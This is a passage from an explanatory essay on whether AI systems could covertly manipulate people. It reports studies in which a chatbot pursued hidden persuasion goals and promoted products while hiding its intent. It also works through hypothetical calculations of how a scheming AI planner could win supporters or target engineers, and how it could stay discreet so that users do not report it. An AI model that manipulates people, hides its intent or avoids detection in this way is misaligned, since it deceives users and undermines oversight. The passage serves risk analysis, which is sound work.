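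The calculation assumes that she believes the bot is impartial. Real readers are warier of a source that keeps pressing the same point, and much of flattery's advantage comes from seeming to have no ulterior motive. A bot with a plan would lose some of that advantage as soon as it started steering readers toward its goal.

Still, experiments show that chatbots can steer people, as they did on elections, petitions and public policy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports nine studies in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model always had a covert goal. The researchers also told it to use particular manipulative techniques with some participants, and not to deceive or invent anything with others. A comparison group read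 one-sided information cards instead. Participants stated their views before and after, then decided whether to act on them, and in one task money was at stake.

The model changed both what people believed and what they did. The effects differed between subjects and between countries, so a technique that works on investors in one country may not work on patients in another. The model was also not consistently more successful when it manipulated more often, so a developer can't judge a chatbot's influence by counting its manipulative remarks. Because people chose the goal in all these studies, the results show what a model can do when given a goal, but not whether it would adopt one on its own.

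Another objection is that very few of a billion users came to serious harm. How much this matters depends on what the planner needs. Suppose a system could win over one person in 1,000. If it needed votes, signatures or money, it could talk to 100 million people and gain 100,000 supporters. If it needed one of five particular engineers, its chance of winning over at least one would be about 0.5%. Small effects on many ordinary people could be enough to gain mass support, and the rare catastrophic delusion hardly matters for that purpose. Neither the delusions nor the opinion experiments are much help in judging whether a system could win over particular engineers, because nobody chose those readers for their access to anything.

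Outsiders also noticed the worst cases, often before the users did. But they noticed because people stopped sleeping or announced missions, and a system that planned its influence would have reason to avoid causing such signs. The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives an idea of how much influence a chatbot loses by being discreet. When the chatbot hid its intent, it lost more than half of its advantage over an ordinary search page, and people's average accuracy in picking out the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%.

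Even telling participants afterwards which books the researchers had promoted had little effect. The share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points, and most of those who had kept their book before still did. Choosing a book is trivial, though, and people might react more strongly if they learned that a chatbot had steered their vote.

Detection matters most to a planner that has to try many people in turn. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being reported, and a single report ends the whole effort. If the planner keeps trying new people until it succeeds or is reported, it has a one in six chance of succeeding first. If it is pleasant enough that only 0.5% of people report it, that chance rises to two in three, even though it is no more persuasive.

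These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often people who resist an attempt to influence them report it. The ratings give some reason to worry, because users tended to approve of the conversations with the most potential to distort their judgement, whereas the agent in AISI's test had no such goodwill.
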